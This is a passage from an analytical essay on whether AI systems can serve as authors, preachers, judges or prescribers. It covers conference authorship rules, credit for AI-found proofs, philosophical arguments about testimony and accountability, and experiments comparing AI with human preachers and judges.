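For its 2027 edition, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, instead publishes every submission under its authors' names. Reviewers can then use language models without breaching confidentiality, although the call for papers still requires the authors' consent. Reviewers must evaluate the work themselves, use AI to support their judgment, and include a section in each review on how they used it. The year before, STOC was more cautious. Authors could opt in to an AI-generated review before the deadline, and the organisers did not pass these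 reviews to the programme committee.

The NIH and STOC differ mostly because they review different things. A grant application describes experiments that nobody has done yet, so a rival who read it could do them first. A STOC submission is a finished proof, and researchers in the field often post theirs online. If a funder copied STOC's solution, it would expose its applicants' ideas.

### A conference that required AI authors

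Agents4Science, an online conference that the Stanford computer scientist James Zou and colleagues ran in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI system to be the first author of every paper. Humans could join as co-authors. AI systems also wrote the first reviews, and human experts then looked at the strongest papers. The organisers accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions and reported that some submissions cited papers that do not exist.

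The experiment gave good evidence on the first two ICMJE tests, since AI systems had done research and drafted papers. It gave little evidence on the fourth, accountability for the work, because problems with a paper often emerge long after a conference ends.

In February 2026, four theoretical physicists who had relied heavily on ChatGPT 5.2 tried a compromise. They added a fifth author, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, "on behalf of" the model, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe it in *What does generative AI mean for science?* This gave the model a kind of credit while limiting the byline to people who could answer correspondence about the paper.

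### Credit for AI proofs in mathematics

Journals wrote their rules for papers in which a person did the research and AI helped, but AI companies now announce mathematical proofs that their models found. Quanta Magazine reported in "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" (November 2026) that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Medical editors' rules, which do not bind mathematicians, would treat a paper signed "OpenAI" differently from one signed "Claude". WAME points out that in most countries an author must be a legal person, which a company is but Claude is not. The ICMJE accepts a group name on a byline if the corresponding author identifies the members who can take credit and responsibility, and each of them passes all four authorship tests. A paper signed "OpenAI" could meet that standard by naming those members, but one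 signed "Claude" could meet it only if somebody at Anthropic also signed.

A dispute in August showed why mathematicians want names attached to results. OpenAI had announced ten results from its Astra model, including one on how densely balls can pack in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that the proof hinged on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, which the paper presented as its own. He called it misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge who examined another of the ten results, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI corrected its announcement, which had claimed that no progress had been made on the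 problems for at least a decade.

Computer-checked proofs do not solve this problem. About a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI announced on 6 October came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a program to check. It can show that a theorem is true, which removes part of the authors' burden, but the program does not check whether they borrowed the key idea from Miller.

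In June 2026, a working group of mathematicians that grew out of a conference in the Netherlands drew up the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which states that "[c]redit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". The International Mathematical Union endorsed the text, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The group gave accountability as one reason, as journals do, and fairness as another, because a model's result draws on a great deal of published human work and naming the model as author hides the people who did it.

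The rule may not protect those people very well. Mathematicians usually cite the results they use directly, not the older results behind them. In *The Leiden Declaration*, the blogger profbachman argues that as AI proofs multiply, more of them will stand between a new theorem and the human work it ultimately depends on. Human names would then drop out of the reference lists even if no AI were ever listed as an author.

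In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the goal of mathematics should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He admits that he too fears for mathematicians' jobs, but he thinks his colleagues often confuse that fear with the aim of research.

The two camps come closest to agreeing on disclosure, although mathematicians disagree about how much is enough. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, sees an urgent need for journals and conferences to require detailed statements. Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, objects that a line such as "GPT-6 pro was used to prove Lemma 1" only assigns credit. She argues that mathematicians never needed a methods section because they all worked in much the same way, by reading, talking and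 thinking. Now that some of them operate a machine instead, she wants a full section on what they did with it.

The older norm requires more than disclosure. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, describes the norm as a duty to understand the argument, verify it personally and take full responsibility for it. A company can promise to take responsibility, but a person who has only typed the question will find it harder to promise understanding. AGMAI also asked the laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, but it cannot make them comply.

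### STOC's test of understanding

STOC's programme committee tried to make that duty checkable. Listed authors must still be human. They may use AI as much as they like, but they must disclose substantive use and show that they understand the paper.

The committee expected people to use AI to solve open problems in fields they did not know, and then be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. It also feared a flood of papers. Submissions to SODA, a sister conference, had risen 50% from the year before, and submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had risen from 20,000 to 60,000. The committee limited each author to five papers. It estimated that STOC would receive 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

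STOC requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes for every submission, in which at least one listed author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but a person must give the talk. The video may not add claims or repair a mistake in the paper. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

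Reviewers do not have to watch the talks, and they could hardly watch them all. Having one member of the 99-person committee watch each 25-minute talk would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours per member. The committee describes the paper as the main thing under review, but it lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This gives reviewers a lot of power over a nervous speaker with a sound proof, although authors can ask the chair for an exception.

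The video is a weaker test than the conference because nobody can interrupt a recording. An author could have a model write the script and then rehearse it. Still, it is hard to explain a proof to experts for 25 minutes without understanding it, and someone who submits five papers alone has to do it five times. The test also covers authors who sincerely accept responsibility for a paper they cannot explain, a case the ICMJE criteria miss.

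The committee calls all of this an experiment. It will tell authors its decisions on 1 February 2027. FOCS, the other main conference in the field, has not chosen its own rules yet. The organisers, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, are using *FOCS community survey* to ask researchers how its reviewing should change, and will take responses until 4 January.

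## Do the reasons hold up?

STOC wants an author who understands the proof, Pope Leo wants a preacher who believes the homily, and medical boards want someone they can discipline. A good argument for one of these demands may not support the others. Besides inspiration, authenticity and accountability, two more reasons come up often enough to need testing. These are competence, the claim that AI does the work too badly, and reciprocity, the claim that a judge should be someone who could be put on trial.

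All five arguments look stronger when AI acts alone than when a person adopts its work. Adopting a draft means reading it, being free to reject it, and then issuing it under one's own name.

### Inspiration and borrowed sermons

In its Latter-day Saint form, the argument from inspiration has three premises:

1. A talk, prayer or blessing is inspired only if God guides the person who gives it.
2. God guides people who seek guidance through study, prayer and effort.
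3. A language model cannot seek guidance.

It follows that a model cannot give an inspired talk, however well it writes, but a person might still be able to give one using words that a model supplied.

Christians argued about whether preachers could use other people's words long before AI could write sermons. In *De doctrina christiana*, a guide for preachers finished in the 420s, the North African bishop Augustine let men who spoke well but could not compose memorise and deliver a better writer's sermon, "supposing them to do it without deception". He answered the charge of theft by saying that the word of God belongs to everyone who obeys it, and that the real thief is the man who preaches well and lives badly. Even if the sermon's eloquent author was wicked, Augustine thought, a good man who delivered it was only receiving what already belonged to him.

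On this view a preacher makes words his own by living in harmony with them, so a priest who lives by a chatbot's homily seems to meet the standard. Augustine also liked the unity that comes when many preachers deliver one teacher's discourse. A bishop who agreed could prefer one carefully checked AI homily in every parish to fifty poor ones. A defender of the rules can answer that Augustine had a "real teacher" in mind, and that even his wicked author had learned the faith from other believers. But a model trained on centuries of sermons has also learned from believers, though indirectly.

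The Latter-day Saint reply is better. Augustine saw a sermon mainly as a way to deliver true doctrine, so who wrote it mattered little to him. Latter-day Saints expect guidance to come while the speaker prepares, so a member who skips the preparation misses the chance to receive it. Augustine's permission therefore undermines the argument only in churches that share his view of what a sermon is for.

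The argument does not work for Catholic sacraments, which the Church considers valid even if the priest feels no guidance. The obstacle for a machine there is that it is not ordained.

A believer might also doubt that only people can receive God's guidance. In the Book of Numbers, God makes a donkey speak to the prophet Balaam, and a chatbot seems no less likely an instrument. The usual answer is that a church relies on what God has promised, not on everything God could do. Latter-day Saints believe God has promised to guide people who study and pray, but has made no such promise about software. People outside the faith can't test this answer, so it can justify a church's rules for its own worship but not a law for anybody else.

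The argument still covers acts whose content believers expect to come from God through the person performing them. One example is the patriarchal blessing, in which an ordained Latter-day Saint gives a member personal counsel that the church regards as inspired. If he read out a chatbot's text, the member would receive the ceremony without that counsel. The argument also covers spontaneous prayer and preparing a talk, though a speaker might receive guidance while revising a machine's draft. It does not apply to set liturgies, translations, or anything that judges and doctors do.

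### Whether a machine can give its word

Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) gives the argument from authenticity its best philosophical support. Moran distinguishes between learning something from a person's behaviour and learning it because the person says so. If a friend goes to the fridge to fetch a beer, a guest has evidence that there is beer. If the friend says there is beer, the friend also takes responsibility for its being true, so the guest can fairly complain if there is none.

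Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Testimony is an assurance, in which a speaker takes responsibility for the truth of a statement and gives the listener a right to complain if it is false.
2. Only someone who can freely take on responsibility can give an assurance.
3. A language model cannot do so.

A model's statement can then be good evidence, but it cannot be testimony.

Moran's account does not depend on the claim that a model has no beliefs and so cannot be sincere. A review of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that he separates two kinds of sincerity. A speaker may believe what he says, or he may have the justification that he presents himself as having. The listener's reason to believe depends on the second kind. For example, a lawyer can have an excellent argument for a claim that she privately doubts.

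A model might have excellent grounds for a diagnosis and still fail Moran's test, because nobody can hold it to its word. For expert witnesses and authors, authenticity mostly means accountability. For preachers, sincerity matters as well, since Leo's parishioners want to know that the priest himself believes. *Priests* (Cameli, 2026) urges clergy not to let AI write their homilies, and extends the plea to parents, teachers and catechists. That fits an argument about sincerity, because a mother can sincerely tell her child why she prays without being ordained.

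A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Moran has described only one way of telling. Small children, for example, tell adults where their toys are but rarely give assurances. The objection seems right about everyday talk, but it matters little here because an oath and an author's signature are among the most explicit assurances people give.

Philosophers disagree more about the third premise. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for making an assertion. A speaker's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn think a model trained to give correct answers may meet the first condition but not the second. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report bad readings. People can track the thermometer's accuracy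 and it responds to their complaints, but a bad reputation doesn't harm it because it has no interests.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion with an argument about respect. He argues that people who converse in good faith care about getting things right for each other, and that such care creates a duty to return it. Nobody owes that kind of respect to today's language models, he says, so they cannot be taking part in good faith and cannot give their word. Readers who think people do owe models some respect will reject that premise. Defenders of machine assertion ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when it comes from a human employee but not from a computer, since passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari replies that people who assert something pass on knowledge by cooperating with the listener,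 so a computer that cannot cooperate must inform passengers in some other way, perhaps as a reliable clock does. He limits his claim to present-day models.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give more weight to how chatbots behave. They note that chatbots are partly meant to inform, can switch between stating facts, telling stories and issuing warnings, and defend or withdraw a claim when challenged. They place chatbots in an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", and compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day and is only partway to being able to assert things.

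*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) goes further. People already form beliefs and make decisions based on AI output, and they adjust their trust by subject and track record, as they would with a witness. The paper argues that anyone who does this has given AI some standing as a source of testimony and needs a principled reason to withhold it elsewhere. But people also adjust their trust in weather forecasts and bathroom scales, neither of which gives testimony. The argument shows that it would be unreasonable to dismiss AI output without examining it, but not that a court should swear in a chatbot. Since courts would not swear in a toddler, even proto-assertion would not be enough to qualify an AI as a witness.

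The practical objection to authenticity is that people in high office constantly use other people's words. Presidents have speechwriters, and in the United States, law clerks, often recent graduates, write first drafts of many judicial opinions. When the blog Wheat & Tares (2025) discussed the Latter-day Saint policy on AI, a reader asked whether using a ghostwriter was any different from using ChatGPT.

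Moran's account allows for ghostwriters. Williams and Bayne explain that someone who reads out a script is a conduit for the person whose statement it is, whereas a spokesperson with freedom to interpret makes her own claims about what her employer thinks. A president who delivers a speechwriter's text is the one giving the assurance, and so is a scientist who adopts a paragraph written by a chatbot, so in both cases there is a person to complain to. On this account, AI may draft almost anything as long as a person adopts the result.

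One reply is that drafting tests the decision for the person who signs it. Judges say that some opinions "won't write", meaning that a conclusion seemed right until someone tried to set out the reasons. A clerk who gets stuck tells the judge. A language model rarely gets stuck and can write fluent reasons for either side, so the judge loses that test, which is perhaps more important than authenticity. A careful judge can recover some of it by asking the model for the opposite judgment and seeing whether it reads just as well.

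The other reply uses Augustine's phrase about deception. A president who reads a speechwriter's words deceives no one, because everyone knows about speechwriters, but a parishioner who hears a priest describe the night he nearly lost his faith assumes it happened. Readers of Wheat & Tares give two smaller examples. One found a father's AI-written birthday wishes "quite insulting". Another used AI to merge three relatives' drafts of an obituary and told the family afterwards, and no one visibly objected. The birthday wishes were worth something only if the father had taken the trouble to write them, while the family wanted an obituary they could agree on. Authenticity rules out delegation where the effort or the experience is the point, as in an apology or a preacher's account of his own faith, but this is true of few judgments, prescriptions or scientific papers.

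### Who answers

Accountability is the reason that professional bodies use most, and its usual form is short:

1. Whoever holds a role in which mistakes can ruin people must be able to answer for them, by explaining the decision and bearing a penalty if it was wrong.
2. An AI system cannot bear a penalty.

So an AI system cannot hold such a role. The second premise is fairly safe for now, for the reason Butlin and Viebahn give about the thermometer. That premise would be weaker if people had good grounds to think that a system cared what happened to it.

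The first premise is weak because human judges do not meet it. In 1971 Harold Stump, a judge in Indiana, approved a mother's request to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised. The girl was told she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth as an adult and sued, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that Stump was immune because he had acted as a judge. American judges can lose office for corruption but generally face no personal penalty for a terrible decision. They are held accountable by having to give reasons for their rulings, which a higher court can overturn. Litigants could appeal against an AI's ruling too, so the threat of punishment is a weak argument against AI judges, even though court systems give accountability as their main reason. The argument is much stronger against AI doctors, because patients can sue human doctors and medical boards can end their careers.

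Another answer to the argument is that a patient injured by an AI refill could get compensation without any human having signed. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, starts from the ordinary law of negligence, under which a victim usually has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Machines that learn can do things their makers did not foresee, so a victim might find nobody to sue. But strict liability makes a company pay whether or not it was at fault, and a public insurance fund could pay instead.

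Danaher thinks compensation does not satisfy people's desire to punish. He cites experiments suggesting that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment and want the punishment to fit the blame. If a robot caused the harm, the robot is not a fit target, and its programmer may not be one either. He calls this unmet desire a retribution gap. He does not conclude that anyone should stop using robots, and it is not obvious that a desire to punish should decide who refills prescriptions. One could argue that fixing the system is a healthier response to an accident when no one is to blame.

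Professional discipline also protects future patients by removing dangerous practitioners. This may be easier with software, because a board has to find careless doctors one at a time, whereas one order could switch off every copy of a faulty program. Boards mostly lack the power to give that order. That is an argument for licensing the software or extending the boards' powers, but not by itself for keeping the role human.

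### Signing for work that nobody checked

The worry that machines leave nobody to blame goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his 2004 description of a responsibility gap, in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, and reports that no proposed solution has won wide agreement. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the discussion treats several problems as one. Even after a victim is paid, it may be unclear who is to blame, who owes the victim an explanation, who owes the public one, and whose job it was to prevent the harm.

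In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) doubts that such gaps are common. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle she cannot control, without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. The vehicle's autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice, so a gap could arise only where everybody had taken proper care. Königs asks those who believe in the gap to identify such cases and explain why they are worrying. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) makes a similar argument. If a doctor reasonably relies on AI and the patient suffers, the case is no more puzzling than an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug.

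Königs is persuasive about a clinic, where investigators know who chose the tool and can ask how carefully they chose it. He is less persuasive where these things are hard to find out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that regulators assign responsibility on the assumption that firms can predict and control the risks they create. It quotes a review for the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, which expects it to be difficult to identify "a de facto responsible party" when AI makes the decisions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers AI systems that have no identifiable owner and might run for a long time before changes in the world made them harmful.

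Requiring a named human is a simple way to deal with this problem. A patient who knows which doctor signed knows where to complain, but without a signature, the patient may have to read the vendor's contract to find out. Eleven consumer, labour and health groups raised this in Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, a 2026 letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards. They cite research suggesting that some AI vendors protect themselves by contract, while patients struggle to get the records that would show what happened.

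But a name on a form can also hide where the fault lies. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed. One was the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The airspeed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at a height where they had little practice doing so. They received much of the blame. The paper's title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

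Suppose a clinic asks one physician to sign 300 AI-drafted renewals a day. Checking them at three minutes a chart would take 15 hours, so she will sign most of them unread. If one harms a patient, she will quickly be blamed under the rule that physicians are ultimately responsible, but the manager who set the quota may never be. Public Citizen and its co-signers call such sign-offs rubber-stamping, and want boards to require records of when clinicians override or reject what the AI proposes.

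Königs's point about carelessness helps distinguish fair blame from scapegoating. If the physician had time to read the charts and didn't bother, blaming her is fair and there is no responsibility gap. But if she had no time, or no way to see what the software had relied on, she is a scapegoat. So accountability justifies requiring a human signature only when the signer has the time, information and authority to refuse, and few of the written rules guarantee all three.

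Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether a person can take responsibility for a machine by declaring it. He rejects the idea that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. But he thinks people can make themselves answerable, meaning that they owe others a moral response for the harm, even after it has occurred. The medical editors' fourth test of authorship, an agreement to be accountable for the work, fits this kind of responsibility well, because an author mainly promises to help settle questions about the work. A rule that makes a physician fully liable for a tool her employer forced on her is closer to the commander's case.

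### Competence

The argument from competence is that a role affecting people's lives should go to whoever does it well, and that AI does it badly, so AI should not have the role. Of the five arguments, it is the most open to evidence, and it has weakened over time, as the Federation of State Medical Boards' outdated remarks about AI's limits show.

According to *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, once machines get better results for patients than people do at the same task, people are obliged to defer to them. A board that had defended human prescribing on grounds of competence alone would then have to require AI.

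Defenders can reply that a low average error rate can hide a high rate in one group of patients. Suppose that in 100,000 renewals doctors would make 2,000 mistakes (2%) and a program only 1,000 (1%), but all of the program's mistakes fall on the 5,000 patients with failing kidneys. One in five of those patients would get a bad renewal, ten times the doctors' rate. Leaving only that group to the doctors would cut the total to about 100 mistakes, so banning either the program or the doctors would lead to more mistakes.

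They can also question the evidence. Public Citizen and the other groups complain that supporters of AI renewals have relied on simulations and company-written studies, in settings unlike those where patients now use the tools. They add that renewing a prescription is more than paperwork, because someone may need to notice a new side effect or an overdue blood test. They also worry that professionals who rely on AI lose their skills. These are good reasons to demand trials before deployment. But these concerns all apply to particular tasks at a particular time, so a rule based on them should state what evidence would end it.

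### A judge who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a reason that better models cannot weaken. They argue that people in a democracy rule themselves, so those who judge should also be exposed to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could face a jury herself next year, but a machine could not, so it should not sit in judgment even if it decided every case more accurately. They accept that, by this reasoning, courts could have robot judges once they have robot defendants.

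Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversible roles are a means to other ends, and that they may be the only way to secure those ends with human judges but not with AI judges. For instance, human judges have a reason to keep trials bearable because they might one day be defendants. With AI judges, a legislature could write bearable procedures into the software, and voters could remove the legislators if it didn't.

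Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) answer such doubts by appealing to mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system, that a judge who could be in the defendant's place is better able to show it, and that it cannot be automated even in principle. A program could hand out lighter sentences, so their claim must be that leniency by formula is not mercy, because mercy means that someone who could rightly punish chooses to hold back.

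Reciprocity, the idea that a judge could also be judged, seems the best argument for keeping judges human. However, judges can most easily imagine being the defendant when the defendant resembles them, so they may show more mercy to people of their own background. Well-off judges are also unlikely to face eviction, even though the same law applies to them. The argument works better for jurors, whom courts summon from the whole community, than for a small group of professional judges.

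Outside the courts, the argument applies to a few roles, such as peer reviewers, who submit papers of their own, and Catholic priests, who go to confession. It doesn't apply to prescribing, because doctors may treat diseases that they could not catch.

### Territory and income

A sceptic may suspect that none of these reasons is the real motive. The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), described professions as competitors for work. Each claims a jurisdiction, a right to diagnose and treat some kind of problem, and defends that claim in law, public opinion and the workplace. New technology can open the work to rivals. A profession that cannot keep all of the work may settle for supervising whoever does it, as physicians did with nurses.

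Abbott's theory fits the rules on AI uncomfortably well. Lawyers and doctors have accepted AI as an assistant under a licence holder's control, the same settlement physicians reached with nurses. As models took over drafting and recall, professional bodies put more weight on judgment, relationships and responsibility. Money is also at stake. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2010 that a licence raises an American worker's pay by about 15%, about as much as union membership does.

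A selfish motive doesn't make an argument false. Dentists who worry about income may also be right that a treatment is dangerous. The evidence of self-interest is mixed, too. The ABA's ethics committee told lawyers to charge less when AI saves them time. Journal editors gain no income by keeping ChatGPT off a byline, and the doctors' own association opposed the rule that Washington's medical commission was drafting. Public Citizen and other groups did write to the Federation asking that state technology officials defer to medical boards on clinical matters, which is a claim of jurisdiction in Abbott's sense. But most of the signatories don't speak for doctors. They include an organisation for homeless people's healthcare, although unions and a social workers' association signed as well.

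Abbott's theory also has a weakness, because it can explain almost any rule. If a profession bans AI, it is defending its territory, and if it accepts AI, it has negotiated a settlement. A more useful test is how a body responds when someone meets its stated objection. If the objection is really about competence, the body should accept a product that has passed good trials. If it is about accountability, the body should accept an insured company that submits to discipline. The American Psychological Association passes the competence test, at least in words, because it accepts that chatbots could be safe and effective. The American Medical Association says AI cannot hold a licence and names no evidence that would change its answer, so the sceptic has a better case there.

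### Four cases, with and without a human

Suppose AI drafts a homily, a court judgment, a scientific paper and a prescription refill. Either the appropriate person adopts each draft, or it takes effect with no human involved. The table shows which reasons would bar each result, leaving aside what the written rules require.

| Case | Inspiration | Authenticity | Accountability | Competence | Reciprocity |
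|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homily, priest adopts it | Only if guidance must come during the writing | Only if it presents a faith or experience he lacks | No | No | No |
| Homily, no human | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody answers for the system | No | No |
| Judgment, judge adopts it | No | No | No | No | No |
| Judgment, no human | No | No | Weakly, since a court could hear an appeal | Until tests cover hard cases | Yes |
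| Paper, scientist adopts it | No | No, if she discloses the AI's part | No, if she can defend it | No | No |
| Paper, no human | No | For reports of data, but not for proofs that anyone can check | Unless a company answers for it | For claims that nobody can check | No |
| Refill, physician adopts it | No | No | No | No | No |
| Refill, no human | No | No | Unless a company or the state answers for it | Until trials show that it is safe | No |

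Once a person adopts the work as their own, only the homily still meets resistance, and that resistance depends on what a church thinks preaching is. Latter-day Saints would probably object to a machine's draft, while Augustine would probably allow it if the preacher lived by it and misled nobody. Catholic law would still bar the unattended homily from Mass for a separate reason, which is that the preacher must be ordained.

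When no human is involved, an AI homily fails because it has no preacher who believes it, and an AI judgment fails mainly because it lacks reciprocity. A reader who is not convinced by Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument for reciprocity has only weaker objections to the judgment.

How much readers need a person to vouch for a paper depends on what it contains. They can run a formal proof through a checker without trusting anyone, so they lose little if no person vouches for it. But if a paper reports that 40 of 200 mice died, readers have to take someone's word for it because they were not in the laboratory. They also need someone to produce the records if the numbers look wrong.

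The case for permanently reserving a role for humans is weakest for prescription refills. A patient who needs blood-pressure tablets wants the right ones, on time, and compensation if they are wrong. Good trials could answer the objection about competence. Strict liability and a board with power over the software could answer most of the objection about accountability. Until these are in place, the case for a physician's review is strong.

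The "adopts it" rows apply only if the person read the draft and could have refused it. The physician with 300 renewals a day belongs in the last row of the table, even though she signs every one.

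## Experiments on AI in reserved roles

Researchers can compare AI's work with a professional's to test the objection that AI does a job badly. They can also test whether people will accept AI in a job that it does well. Many experiments mix these two questions. If worshippers prefer a priest's sermon to a robot's, they may dislike the robot's sermon, its voice, or the idea of a robot preaching.

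Experiments on performance and acceptance need different designs. A performance test hides whether a person or AI did the work and scores the result. An acceptance test gives everyone the same work and changes only the label, telling some participants that a person produced it and others that AI did. If researchers assign the labels at random, a difference in ratings too large to be chance must come from the label.

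### Preaching

*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies. The first took place at Kodaiji, the Kyoto temple where the android Mindar preaches. Over six weeks the researchers surveyed visitors as they left two neighbouring buildings, one with Mindar inside and one with a human preacher. They analysed answers from 398 people, leaving out those who had come specially to see the android. Each visitor received 1,000 yen (about $8) and could give any of it to the temple.

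Of the visitors who heard the robot preacher Mindar, 68% donated, compared with 80% of those who heard the human preacher. Visitors also rated the human preacher as more credible, at 3.51 versus 3.12 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

The researchers did not assign these visitors to a building, and the two preachers gave different sermons. The audiences also differed from the start, with 39% of Mindar's listeners believing in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier gifts, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured.

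The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, fixed most of this. A robot and a human gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching* on different days, in random order. The 239 visitors rated the robot 1.15 points lower for credibility on the five-point scale, and those who heard it donated less and were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. However, the researchers randomised days, not people, over only two weeks, and analysed the visitors as if each had been assigned separately. Two or three days with unusually generous visitors could therefore have affected the results more than the published analysis accounts for.

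Only the third study isolates the effect of labeling a sermon as AI-written. The researchers recruited 274 Christians online and gave them all the same sermon to read, which one of the researchers had written. They told some readers that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. Readers then imagined hearing it at their own church and rated how committed they would feel on a ten-point scale. Commitment averaged 5.41 with the AI label and 6.41 with the human one, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. The AI label lowered the author's credibility much more, from 7.55 to 4.40. Readers could apparently doubt the author and still get something from the sermon.

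This is good evidence about acceptance but no evidence about performance, because no AI wrote or delivered anything. The outcome is also a guess about how someone would feel. The title's claim that robot preachers undermine commitment is based on one small donation or one imagined Sunday service, whereas a regular churchgoer hears about fifty sermons a year.

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* covers a longer period. Its five studies found that religion has declined fastest in countries and regions with many robots, and that people who enter occupations with more exposure to AI tend to become less religious. But these studies mostly compare places and jobs, so they cannot show whether having a robot preach drives people away.

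Later research on religious chatbots has mostly collected people's views, without a comparison group. In *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026), participants objected most strongly when AI spoke as a deity instead of describing one. One man complained of videos in which Krishna says things that are not in the *Gita*, and another found a *Gita* chatbot confident but generic. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), some participants thought AI could guide them without threatening their standing among friends, because it was outside their social circle, while others feared it would come between them and God. For *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026), chaplains who support students built their own chatbots and then discussed them.

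These studies help explain why a robot preacher loses credibility. They do not measure whether a grieving person gets as much from a chatbot as from a minister, which a diocese would need to know before offering a chatbot.

### Whether a model follows the law

In 2017 and 2018 the legal scholars Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 US federal judges an invented car-crash case and 50 minutes to decide it. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same case materials to GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model when they ran the test in 2025.

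Klerman and Spamann gave judges a case in which a driver has badly injured his friend, and her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life are worth $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law does not. The two friends live in one of these states and crash in the other, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies. Some judges received a version set in a Wyoming court, where a simple rule picks the state in which the crash happened. Others received a version set in South Dakota, where a looser standard picks the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend deserved sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

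In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the law that the designers counted as correct, while the judges chose it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on GPT-5's choices or the judges'. Posner and Saran then tried other models.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
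| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the friends' home state every time, which was correct in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming. The newest models in the test did not make this error.

The judges' score probably makes their performance look worse than it was. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, because it lets a judge weigh several connections to each state. The judges followed the law about 77% of the time on average in the four Wyoming versions, where the rule is plain, and about 45% in the South Dakota versions. GPT-5 therefore beat the judges by roughly 23 points under the clear rule, not 48.

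Judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%, and they fell further short under the loose standard than under the rule. Some may have thought it unjust to take two-thirds of a disfigured woman's award. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and Kansas's did so in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. GPT-5 did not show this pattern. People who want judges to apply the law as written will count this as a strength, but those who think discretion exists to prevent injustice may not.

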